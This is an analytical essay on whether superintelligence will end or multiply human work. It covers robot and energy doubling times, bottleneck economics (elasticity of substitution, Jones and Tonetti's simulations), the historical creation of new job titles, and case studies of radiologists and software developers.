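The pace of growth matters more than the starting number. Whether China shipped 20,000 humanoids or 40,000 changes the number of doublings needed by at most one. If only 500 of the 50,000 are really capable, the world needs between six and seven more doublings. If each robot works around the clock and replaces four people, it needs two fewer.

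With a doubling every two years, somebody could train for a manual trade now, practise it for three decades and retire at about the time robots caught up. In that case, the view that superintelligence would multiply human work could be right. With a doubling every three months, robots would catch up in about the time an apprenticeship takes.

If the number of robots doubled every year, most of them would be built in the last few years. After 12 of the 16 years, there would be only one robot for every 17 workers. People would do nearly all the physical work for more than a decade, and robots could then take over most of it in about four years. Someone looking at employment figures in the twelfth year might reasonably conclude that the end-of-work view was wrong.

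Lee, the sceptic, expects going from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots to take 10 to 20 years, which is about as fast as annual doubling from today's stock. He therefore disagrees with those who forecast an industrial explosion more about when there will be a robot worth building in such numbers than about how fast robots could then be built.

### Factories, chips and electricity

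With today's methods, robot makers could not keep doubling their output every three months, because factories take longer than that to build. Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic for a new robot factory in China if money is not a constraint. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more, although a manufacturer could convert an existing car plant in six to ten months.

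The supply of parts also limits how many robots can be made. A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. At today's output of precision reducers, the world could make at most about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times as many as it made in 2025. Reducers don't need the extreme precision of computer chips, so suppliers could expand. Denain and Rivière think that if demand exploded at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

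Wartime production suggests this is plausible. US output of fighter planes was growing by 25% a year before the Second World War effort took hold, and then nearly tripled every year. Denain and Rivière's forecast also assumes that ordinary managers and workers run everything, and it mostly leaves out robots that help build robots, so it covers the slow beginning of an industrial explosion, before that feedback starts.

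The same figures suggest that building robots would employ only a small share of the world's workers. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories for 10 million humanoids a year would need about 40,000 construction workers, and then 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them. Even the highest total is about one in 20,000 of the world's workers. Mines, parts suppliers and power plants would need more workers, but if superintelligence does multiply human work, most of that work will have to come from what people do with the new abundance.

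Chip plants take longer to bring into production than robot factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced AI chips, broke ground on its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. Lee argues that chipmaking also depends on things that thousands of specialists know about particular machines and that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the equipment and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies would train AI on the specialists' tasks, because that would be very profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error.

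In a comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, one reader suggests that advanced chips will be the main bottleneck for the industrial explosion. Binder replies that chips make up only a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that starting more plants can offset a longer wait for each one. The first point depends on how much computing power it takes to replace a person. Binder assumes that one $425,000 server can do the thinking of more than a hundred workers, based on an estimate of the brain's computing power whose plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. If the true requirement were a hundred times higher, each worker would need most of a server. When Binder tested costs ten times higher for both robots and computing, the economy still doubled in just over two years.

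Electricity generation is slow to expand because the industry is already large and its equipment is expensive. Binder expects generation to take about four years to double after AGI arrives, and another two to double again. People do much of the installation today. MIT News quotes a founder of Charge Robotics, a company that automates solar construction, who visited a site where workers had assembled about 2 million panels by hand. The largest US solar companies told him that labour shortages were their biggest obstacle to growth. Another solar robot, Maximo, installs more than one panel a minute and roughly halves the labour time, according to company figures reported by Notebookcheck, but it needs two people to operate it. Machines like this speed up a crew without replacing it, which is what the more-work view expects over the next few years.

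### Power that doubles in weeks

The limits so far come mostly from today's technology. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* (2026) examines how fast an energy supply could grow if engineers designed it purely for speed.

The calculation starts from the energy payback time, the time a power source takes to generate the energy used to make it. If a panel takes 100 units of energy to make and produces 10 a day, the payback time is ten days, and an economy that runs on such panels can't reproduce them any faster. Today's large solar installations need about a year. Most of a panel's mass is there to help it survive outdoors for 25 years, which is pointless if the whole system will be many times larger within a year.

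Binder therefore designs every part to last one year. The panel becomes a thin plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which machines unroll and staple to the ground like the sheeting farmers lay over soil. With iron-air batteries for the night and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines, the system generates as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. After adding the energy and time needed to build the factories, Binder finds that the energy supply doubles in 16 days. Other versions of the design take between about ten days and a month to double it, even if materials spend up to 12 days in transit at every step.

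The result depends on several assumptions:

- Robot labour is abundant, so nothing waits for a crew.
- Manufacturers can mass-produce perovskite tandem cells, which stack two light-absorbing layers and do not yet exist at scale.
- A catalyst in the batteries lasts a year, although researchers have demonstrated it for only hundreds of hours.
- Some materials can be replaced or found elsewhere, since known reserves of caesium and iodine would run out after a few doublings of world power.

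None of these looks impossible, and the estimate doesn't rest on any one component. Robot labour is the assumption that matters most for human work, because it means the calculation starts after construction has stopped needing people. People taking instructions through earpieces could also unroll plastic film, but there aren't enough of them to keep doubling the pace every 16 days.

An energy supply that doubles in weeks would not make everything else double in weeks. In another calculation in Part 4, Binder makes energy free and leaves the rest of today's technology unchanged. The economy's doubling time falls only from about seven months to five and a half, because steel and machine tools become the limit. Binder thinks robots and silicon chips, with their long supply chains, could limit growth even more, but finds them harder to analyse from basic physics.

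Forethought expects nanotechnology to remove some of these limits, because small things are quicker to build. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Forethought suggests that the fastest possible doubling time for robots is days or weeks. In a later conversation, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings and call this stage atomically precise manufacturing.

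Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) objects to this style of argument. Fruit flies prove that a physical thing can double in days, but they are weak evidence about what AI could build. Epoch AI complains that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. It proposes that researchers choose one technology, specify the number of AI workers and their equipment, and estimate how long development would take. Binder's solar design is the only public example it could think of.

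The objection is a good one, and it applies to both sides. Nobody has done a calculation showing that nanotechnology would arrive two years after superintelligence, or that it would take 50. Epoch AI defends the method with the case of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. He was right, and the first rocket reached space 41 years later. A sound design can show that something is possible decades before anyone builds it, but nobody has calculated how much superintelligence would shorten that gap.

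### Learning the work

Forethought and Binder assume that AI can already control robots and run factories competently. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence*, an earlier statement of the fast view, expects AI systems that have automated AI research to solve robotics soon afterwards. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that such systems could not solve robotics from inside a data centre. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

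Reed thinks AI becomes good at whatever it can practise. Programming is unusual because the internet contains enormous amounts of actual code. For most other jobs it contains descriptions and advice, and learning from those is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. Even an AI that learned a thousand times more from each example would learn nothing where there are none.

Simulated practice also requires somebody to know what success looks like. On one well-known programming test, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. When success depends on what customers or voters want, that information does not exist until they respond to something. Reed concludes that superintelligence across all fields would have to wait for slow and expensive deployment throughout the economy. He calls his claims bombastic and admits that he would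 like them to be true.

The argument is much stronger for some jobs than for others. A robot can check whether a bolt is tight, and simulators reproduce gravity accurately, although they are less reliable about friction and soft materials. Nobody can simulate an election well enough to practise winning one. An industrial explosion consists mostly of construction, machining and assembly, so its speed doesn't depend on whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters, as Binder says.

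Experiments can also run in parallel. If 50,000 humanoids worked around the clock and shared what they learned, they would collect 137 years of experience every day. That would help with skills that improve with practice, such as handling cables. It would do little to speed up testing whether a joint lasts five years, which can take up to five years however many joints are tested at once.

Better design can shorten the time needed to test new hardware. A solar panel that only has to last one year needs a much shorter test than one that has to last 25. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* (2026) applies the same idea to the rest of industry, with cheaper, short-lived equipment and factories without the features that only human workers need. Robots may not need human dexterity, since an engineer can attach a drill directly to a robot's arm instead of teaching the robot to hold one.

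For these reasons the delay would be shorter, but it would not disappear, because somebody still has to collect the first data from real workplaces. Forethought notes that such data is expensive to gather, but AI-directed labour would supply it as a by-product. Millions of people wearing cameras while they wire houses and repair pumps would record their work, including their mistakes and how they fixed them. The slow deployment that Reed expects would give these people plenty to do, and the recordings would help to train the robots that could replace them.

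## How tasks that machines cannot do keep people in demand

Even if AI takes over most office work and robots multiply, machines will become able to do some tasks much later than others. Many economists expect the remaining tasks to hold back growth and keep people in work. This is their main reason for doubting both explosive growth and an early end to human labour.

### Why the scarcest task sets the limit

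Suppose a builder works alone for 50 weeks a year and spends five weeks designing each house and five weeks putting it up, finishing five houses a year. If software then produces the designs instantly and for free, output doubles to ten houses. Improving the software further can't raise output, because each house still takes five weeks to put up.

Economists describe the whole economy in a similar way. Output (Y) combines the amounts of many tasks (Y₁, Y₂ and so on), and σ is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily one task makes up for another. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, write the combination as

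Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a task's term in the sum shrinks as its amount grows. If machines supply an unlimited amount of one task, its term falls to zero and only the other terms limit output. If every task but one becomes unlimited, output equals the amount of the remaining task. That task is a bottleneck because it limits total output however cheap and plentiful everything else becomes.

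With σ = 0.5, the formula simplifies to 1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …, which is the builder's case: 1/Y is the time per house, and each term on the right is the time one task adds. If σ were 1 or above, unlimited output in a single task would make total output unlimited, so the argument depends on σ being below 1.

Suppose an economy has σ = 0.5, 100 equally important tasks and 100 workers, one for each task. Machines take over 50 of the tasks and do unlimited amounts of them for free. Those tasks no longer limit output, so it doubles. The 50 displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, which now have two workers each, and output doubles again. Output per worker is therefore four times what it was.

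If machines take over a share b of the tasks, each of the two effects multiplies output per worker by 1/(1 − b), so together they multiply it by 1/(1 − b)². For example, if machines take over 90 of 100 tasks, the remaining ten have ten workers each, and output per worker rises 100-fold.

Wages rise just as much. Nobody earns anything from the machines' output, because it is free, so all the income goes to the workers. The size of the increase depends heavily on the elasticity (the general formula is 1/(1 − b) raised to the power 1/(1 − σ)):

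| Share of tasks automated | Output per worker, σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 90% | 27 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 99% | 720 times | 10,000 times | 100 million times |

This holds only while some task still needs people. In this example, workers are most valuable just before machines take over the last such task. After that, workers have no other task to move to, output no longer depends on them, and the reason for their high wages disappears.

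Nobody in the example gets extra work, either. The same 100 people work before and after, but the number of tasks they share falls from 100 to ten.

### Bottlenecks and singularities

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) applied this reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They started from Baumol's cost disease, William Baumol's 1967 observation that industries with fast-growing productivity often shrink as a share of the economy. Farming became so productive that people now spend little of their income on food and more on services that improve slowly. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

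In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, so automation approaches 100% without ever reaching it. Growth settles at a steady rate, and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income, even when they do only a tiny fraction of the tasks. But according to a footnote, nearly all income can go to the owners of capital if automation is fast enough relative to investment. This is a big qualification because people disagree about how fast automation will be.

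Aghion and colleagues also asked what it would take to produce a singularity, by which they mean one of two things. Either the growth rate rises without limit while output stays finite at every date, or output becomes infinite by a definite date. Full automation of the production of goods could bring about the first, given continued technical progress. Full automation of research could bring about the second, if each discovery makes the next one easier. With an elasticity below 1, automating 99% of the tasks isn't enough for either. (Human tasks limit AI research in the same way in Tadepalli's model.)

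Even if a machine in the model improves itself until its intelligence is infinite, the direct effect on output might be modest as long as production also needs physical tasks. But if the superintelligence also finds ways to speed up innovation in physical work, output explodes too. This exception covers most of what people who expect an industrial explosion have in mind, so the model doesn't refute them. To support their view, they have to show that a superintelligence would speed up that innovation.

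A bottleneck need not involve people. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have become only modestly more efficient, and the laws of thermodynamics limit how much more they can improve. A shortage of electricity could slow growth even in an economy run entirely by machines, but it wouldn't create jobs for people. Arguments that growth will be slow are therefore weaker evidence about human work than they first appear.

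### An explosion that takes decades

Charles Jones, who worked on both papers, made the case for a general audience in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and electricity, antibiotics, computers and the internet did not change that long-run rate. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive, because somebody still has to decide what to calculate.

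*Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, adds that software makes up only about 2% of the US economy, so making it all free would help, but not enormously.

Jones contrasts radiologists with Uber drivers. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet there are more of them today and they earn more. Radiologists do more than read scans, so automating three-quarters of their tasks can make the rest of their time more valuable. When AI can do the whole job, as with driving, wages fall.

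To put dates on the argument, Jones and Tonetti first studied past automation. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most of the benefit of automation came from moving tasks from people to these faster-improving machines. If American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of the productivity growth that followed.

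Jones and Tonetti then simulated the future with an elasticity of 0.3, in a model where automation also speeds up research and research speeds up automation. They ran two main scenarios:

- If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been with constant growth.
- If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth reaches nearly 10% a year by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

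In Jones's newer simulations, presented in May 2026, annual growth in the fast scenario reaches 13% by 2040. He concludes that growth could explode, "but slowly". This is slow only compared with an intelligence explosion, since income doubles in less than six years at that rate.

Workers' eventual share of income depends on whether machines ever take over the last tasks. If they do, capital ends up with all the income, but if a few tasks always need people, labour does. In the historical scenario, growth is practically the same in both cases for the next 75 years, so people might not be able to tell from growth statistics which outcome to expect.

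The measurements behind the simulations are uncertain. To estimate how quickly machines had taken over work in the past, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and say how far each was automated in each period. They call this a "heroic measurement". If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the machines' minimum lead over people in the private business sector falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti's forecast of the gain in income by 2060 also fell between drafts, from 19% in January 2026 to 13% in March.

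The fast scenario is also not really an upper limit, although the paper treats the two scenarios as extremes. Machines in it improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, whereas Genewein and colleagues estimated that the cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold every year. Robots and buildings improve far more slowly, so Jones and Tonetti's figure could still be close to the average for the whole economy, but it looks much too low for cognitive work.

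### When office workers crowd into physical jobs

If AI masters cognitive work well before robots are ready, physical work becomes the bottleneck. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if AI did half of labour's tasks infinitely well, output would rise by less than a fifth. Those tasks account for about a third of the economy, and the calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3.

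But this calculation assumes that the displaced office workers stay idle. If they all moved into physical jobs and did them as well as the people already there, output would rise by about 48% under the same equation. Wages would fall by more than 60%, however, because twice as many people would share the same vehicles, tools and buildings. Equipment would become the scarce input, and its owners would receive most of the income. If the stock of equipment doubled too, output would be 2.4 times as high as before, and wages would rise by almost 80%.

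In the earlier example, wages could only rise because machines were free and unlimited in every task they could do. If machines do the thinking for free but equipment for physical work is still scarce, automation can lower wages even though people remain necessary.

Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist, and Ioana Marinescu, the economist who doubted Musk's timeline, model this possibility in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025). They divide the economy into an intelligence sector, which covers everything people can do remotely, and a physical sector, which covers work that needs a person or machine on site. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, however much thought they require. The intelligence sector is large, since 60% of workers could do their jobs remotely at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic.

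Output needs both intelligence and physical work, so the benefit of additional intelligence eventually levels off. In *Intelligence saturation*, Kording compares this to baseball, where an infinitely clever player would still miss some balls because an arm can move only so fast.

As AI takes over intelligence tasks, cheap intelligence makes physical work more productive, which raises wages. But displaced workers also crowd into physical jobs, which lowers them. In the baseline simulation, the productivity gain is stronger early on and the crowding is stronger later, so wages rise and then fall. People who see their pay rise in the early years might wrongly conclude that automation will benefit them in the long run.

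Wages follow different paths under other assumptions. If the stock of AI capital doubles every six months, wages rise while intelligence tasks are being automated and level off some time after AI does them all. If AI capital doubles every two years and virtual products can easily replace physical ones, wages rise, fall, and then rise again once AI does all the intelligence tasks. Kording says the rise and fall is not a prediction, because it depends on numbers nobody knows precisely.

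The most important of those numbers is how readily virtual products can replace physical ones. If pupils learn just as well from an AI tutor at home as from a teacher in a classroom, output grows more, but teachers have less protection. Kording thinks economists could and should measure this. He also suggests watching the share of people in intelligence jobs, because in the model automation cannot reduce wages unless that share falls. A falling share would be a more useful warning than wages, which might still be rising.

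Kording and Marinescu's evidence that intelligence saturates varies in strength. They point out that people with the very highest earnings have slightly lower cognitive ability than those just below them, and that children with IQs above 140 did not all become very successful. But human intelligence covers a narrow range, so these findings are very weak evidence about a system that outperforms tens of thousands of experts. The record of information technology is better evidence. Computers and software became far cheaper, yet even at the peak they added no more than one percentage point a year to economic growth.

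One reader of Kording's post objected, much as Cotra does, that a lack of intelligence may be the main thing holding robots back, in which case physical jobs would protect workers only briefly. The model can't settle this because it assumes that machines replace people much less easily in physical work.

### How long the hard tasks stay hard

Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes their disagreement largely to how much importance economists attach to bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of substitution, 0.3, is one obvious place to look for a mistake. They base it on studies of how easily capital replaces labour. One review of many studies gives an average of 0.3, and two newer papers give 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such estimates as upper limits, because the estimates also include the effect of firms automating more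 tasks.

An error in this number would matter a lot for estimates of people's future wealth, as the worked example showed, but less for whether their work is still needed. At any value below 1, output stays finite until machines can do the last essential task.

A more serious problem is that these estimates describe an economy where machines improve by a few per cent a year. Nobody has observed what firms do when one task costs thousands of times as much as the others. They would probably reorganise production to avoid that task. Jones and Tonetti list rewiring a renovated building among the tasks people seem likely to perform for at least several decades. If electricians became extremely expensive, owners might replace old buildings with prewired, factory-made ones. Kording and Marinescu likewise allow that technology might gradually turn physical tasks into virtual ones, which would raise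 the elasticity.

High wages also give firms a reason to automate the remaining tasks. Suppose workers in the economy with 90% of its tasks automated used to earn $30 an hour and now earn $3,000. A slow, clumsy robot that does an hour's worth of work for $1,000 would be far too expensive today, but in that economy it would replace them at once. The only tasks safe from this pressure are those that machines can't do at any price.

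*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a related result with a model in which machines get better at tasks as they accumulate data. When the tasks complement one another, more investment goes to those with little data, and automation keeps spreading. In this model, a shortage of training data, which Reed considers a lasting obstacle, would attract the investment needed to fix it. The model gives no estimate of how many years that would take in a kindergarten or on a building site.

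Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the remaining bottlenecks are no longer human. The post predicts robots that can do general labour as well as a typical person by around the end of this decade, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. It also notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI.

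The post is right that bottlenecks such as a shortage of energy or steel won't support wages if robots can do whatever people can. Its 2030 date is much less convincing. It relies partly on METR's finding that AI completes ever longer computer tasks, which the post extends to physical work. The humanoid robots of 2026 give little reason to think physical skills are improving as fast. Jones's own example is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than 20 years after autonomous vehicles competed in the US defence research agency's 2005 race. Millions of AI researchers could shorten the next such delay, but it would have to be much shorter for robots to replace electricians by 2030.

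## Whether new tasks for people replace the automated ones

An electrician whose work stays hard to automate could become very well paid, but more and more people would compete for fewer and fewer tasks. The view that superintelligence would multiply human work is right only if people also gain new tasks.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang expects new tasks to replace the automated ones, because he thinks people have more ideas than they can carry out. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AI will 'probably' bring 4-day work weeks*, quotes him as saying "I'm always waiting for work to get done because I've got more ideas". Huang thinks most companies are in the same position and would use higher productivity to pursue more of their ideas. Burleigh (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO says that AI agents will make workers busier than ever* that by April 2026 Huang was describing AI agents that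 harass and micromanage their users. Huang also forecast that more people would be working at the end of this industrial revolution than at its start.

This argument explains why Huang would be busier, but not why his employees would be. He is waiting for them to finish their work. If AI agents finish it sooner, he can start on his next idea, but the employees may have nothing to do. His new ideas will create work for them only if people still do part of what each idea requires.

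As long as that is true, AI could increase demand for people in three ways. Cheaper products could sell in larger quantities, projects that used to cost too much could become worth doing, and new occupations could appear.

### When cheaper output means more jobs

Suppose 100 joiners each make ten tables a month and sell all 1,000 of them at $200. A new tool doubles each joiner's output, and competition halves the price to $100. If sales rise to 1,500 tables, the trade needs only 75 joiners. At 2,000 it needs the same 100, so employment grows only if sales more than double. At 3,000 it needs 150.

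That condition is hard to meet, and usually harder than in the example, because wages are only part of a product's cost. If wages were half the cost of a table, doubling each joiner's output would reduce the price only to $150, but sales would still have to double to keep everyone employed.

The condition also gets harder to meet as machines do more. If each joiner could make 100 times as many tables, sales would have to rise 100-fold to keep the same number of joiners employed. If machines made tables without any joiners, selling more tables would not create jobs for joiners.

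The part of the argument closest to Huang's own concerns projects that used to be too expensive. A shop owner who would gain $20,000 from a custom stock-control program will not pay $50,000 for it. If AI reduces the price to $10,000, the project goes ahead, and any part of the $10,000 that goes to a person pays for extra human work. If AI agents do the whole project, the shop owner gets a useful program without hiring a programmer.

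### Displacement and reinstatement

New occupations matter most over the long run. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe two opposing effects on the labour share. Automation lowers it by moving tasks from people to machines, which they call displacement, and new tasks that require people raise it again, which they call reinstatement.

In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) argue that new tasks help explain two facts that automation alone can't: the labour share has both risen and fallen over the decades, and people now do a wider variety of work than they used to, even though machines have taken over so much of it.

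People could gain a new task for every one they lose to machines and still end up with a smaller share of income. Suppose an economy spends equal amounts on 100 tasks and people do 60 of them, so the labour share is 60%. Machines then take over ten of the 60, and the labour share falls to 50%. If ten new tasks for people appear, people do 60 tasks out of 110, and the labour share is only about 55%. Getting back to 60% takes 25 new tasks.

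Automation can displace workers quickly. AT&T, which ran the US telephone network, introduced mechanical switching city by city between 1920 and 1940. Within a decade of a city's changeover, the number of local telephone operators fell by 50% to 80%. New work may not appear as quickly or in the same city.

### Eighty years of new job titles

In *New Frontiers* (2024), Autor, Chin and colleagues measured how much new work has appeared in the United States since 1940. Census respondents describe their jobs in their own words, and coders match each answer to an index of about 30,000 job titles. When coders repeatedly see an answer that doesn't fit, managers decide whether the job is distinct and common enough to add. The economists compared successive editions of the index and discarded titles that only reworded old ones.

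The new job titles include airplane designer in 1950, mental-health counselor in 1970, artificial intelligence specialist in 2000 and sommelier in 2010. Sommeliers existed long before 2010, so some new titles are for old jobs that became common. Some titles reflect changing tastes or higher incomes rather than new technology.

Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 held job titles added since 1940. This is probably too high, because they didn't know how many people held each title and assumed that if 5% of the titles in an occupation were new, 5% of its workers held those titles. For a 2026 paper, they used people's actual answers from 2011 to 2023 and found that 18.3% of workers held titles introduced since 1970, compared with about one in three under the older method. The direct count may be somewhat low, because they counted doubtful matches as old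 work.

New job titles absorbed 18.3% of the workforce over about five decades, or less than 4% per decade. If AI automated half of all jobs within ten years, and everyone who lost one needed a new kind of job, new work would have to appear about 13 times as fast. In practice, the required pace would be slower, because many people would move into existing occupations. But there is little historical evidence that new occupations could appear quickly enough on their own.

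Autor and colleagues also examined where new work comes from by comparing the text of US patents with descriptions of jobs. They call a patent augmenting if it resembles what an occupation produces, and automating if it resembles the tasks its workers perform. For example, they linked a patent for strengthening fingernails to the occupation that includes nail technicians, and one for automatic mail processing to mail handlers. Augmenting patents led to new job titles and more employment, while automating patents reduced employment and led to no new titles.

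The balance between the two effects worsened after 1980. From 1940 to 1980, occupations with 10% more exposure to augmenting patents grew by roughly an extra 0.5% per decade, but after 1980 the gain fell to about 0.3%. The loss from 10% more exposure to automating patents rose from about 0.3% to 0.5%. MIT News summarises the study as finding that technology has replaced more US jobs than it has generated, particularly since 1980. Autor and colleagues are more cautious, warning that their measures are too novel for definitive conclusions. Their estimates for the earlier period are also very imprecise.

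New work continued to appear after 1980, but it went to different people. Before then, much of it was in factories and offices and paid middling wages. Since then, graduates have mostly found it in the professions, and people without degrees have increasingly found it in low-paid personal and health services. Even if new tasks fully replaced the old ones, the people who lost the old tasks might not get the new ones.

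New work pays better only for a while. People whose job titles first appeared between 2000 and 2018 earn almost 5% more than similar people in older jobs, but those whose titles date from the 1970s earn no more. Autor and colleagues think this is probably because expertise stops being scarce as more people acquire it. If AI acquired it too, the extra pay could disappear much sooner.

### Which part of the job goes

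The number of tasks that machines take over poorly predicts what happens to an occupation. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson compare two kinds of US clerk who lost routine work to computers over four decades. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% and their numbers fell by 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% and their numbers rose by 175%.

Software took over accounting clerks' simple tasks, such as filing and arithmetic, and left them with the hard problems. Fewer people could do the remaining work, and pay rose for those who could. Scanners and software took over inventory clerks' expert tasks of tracking stock and calculating prices, and left them with counting and shelving. Far more people could do that work, so employment rose and pay fell.

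Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured the expertise a task required by how specialised the vocabulary in its description was. They found that when an occupation's expertise requirements rose by one standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations), its wages rose by 18%.

This complicates Huang's forecast of more jobs. Computers clearly created a lot of work for inventory clerks, but few people would choose that work as a model for the future. It may also change again, since Amazon now wants robots to do much of the physical work in its warehouses. Autor and Thompson expect fewer jobs to remain there, but they expect those jobs to require more expertise and pay better.

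### Radiologists

Huang uses radiology as an example, saying that AI has made radiologists more efficient and that they now process more scans than ever. But Wilkins argues in *Nvidia CEO Says Instead of Taking Your Job, AI Will Force You* that a shortage of radiologists more likely explains the heavier workload.

Demand for radiologists is strong. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that their average US salary reached $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than a year before. Caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. But the number of radiologists has grown by only about 10% in ten years. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports similar growth, 12% between 2010 and 2022, even though training places increased by a third.

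An ageing population and a slow supply of new doctors would raise pay and workloads even without AI. Radiology Business' *Neiman Institute highlights key policy issues and solutions in radiology* also cites defensive medicine and scans ordered by non-physicians as causes. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* cites a 2024 estimate that only 48% of radiologists used AI at all. So Wilkins is probably right about the main cause. Radiology is good evidence that AI can beat doctors on benchmarks for years without eliminating their jobs, but weak evidence that AI creates work for them.

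The earlier switch from film to digital images gives better evidence that cheaper scans lead to more scans. When Vancouver General Hospital made the switch, its radiologists' productivity rose within a year by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans. Across the United States, imaging per 1,000 insured patients grew by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Doctors had ordered whole-body CT scans only for exceptional trauma cases, but the scans became common once results came back quickly. Mousa reports that no radiologists were laid off. A 60% increase in imaging more than offsets a 27% gain in productivity, but not a 98% gain. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different places, but it suggests that even a large increase in demand won't offset every gain in productivity.

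*The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (Langlotz, 2025) projects that AI could reduce radiologists' hours by 33% within five years, with a range of 14% to 49%. Langlotz, a radiology professor at Stanford, went through radiologists' work task by task and had to guess many of the inputs. He expects growth in the number of scans to more than offset the reduction.

By Langlotz's own figures, growth in the number of scans would nearly offset the time saved on each one. If each scan took a third less time, the number of scans would have to rise by about half in five years to keep radiologists' total hours constant. Langlotz says the volume of CT, MRI and similar scans nearly doubled over the past decade, which is about 40% in five years. At that rate, total hours would fall by around 5%. Few if any radiologists would lose their jobs, since thousands of posts are unfilled, and Langlotz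 thinks 33% is near the upper end of what will happen because not every hospital will adopt every tool. But another five years of similar gains could leave a surplus of radiologists.

Automation is further along in breast screening. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) cites two trials as support for AI replacing routine reading. AI reduced human reading by 44% in one and 46% in the other without worse results, although a radiologist remained accountable throughout. Screening would have to expand by about 80% to use the time saved, which is unlikely where health services invite women of fixed ages at fixed intervals.

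Radiologists also have other tasks, but how much these protect them depends on the share of their time spent reading scans. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. Langlotz averages two other studies and gets 67% for performing and interpreting scans. If AI did all of that work, each radiologist could handle 1.6 times as many cases by the first figure and three times as many by the second. One reader of Mousa's article pointed out that many radiologists now work remotely and do almost nothing but read scans.

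*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) is a more direct study of AI in use. It followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced a tool that detects blood clots in the lungs. The number of scans rose by 16%, while the number each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. This implies that roughly 40% fewer radiologists were reading these scans in a typical month. The rest may have moved to other scans, but demand for this one task grew much less than output per person.

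More scans do create work for the people who operate the scanners. In *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, O'Donnell and Jones (2026) report that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 radiologic technologists, roughly 600 fewer than they would expect in a labour market of its size. O'Donnell and Jones run training programmes, so they have an interest in the shortage. They also worry that AI is taking the routine work that beginners used to learn on.

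### Software engineers

Software is a harder test, because AI already writes most of the code at companies such as Anthropic. Programmers also lack the licensing and insurance rules that protect radiologists.

Even so, the United States had a record 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out in 2022, according to TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University. TPRI also cites case studies in which AI raised output per developer by 30%, 50% or more. If those gains applied to all developers, 19% more developers would be producing 55% to 80% more software than in 2022. Demand would then have grown faster than productivity, as Huang's argument requires.

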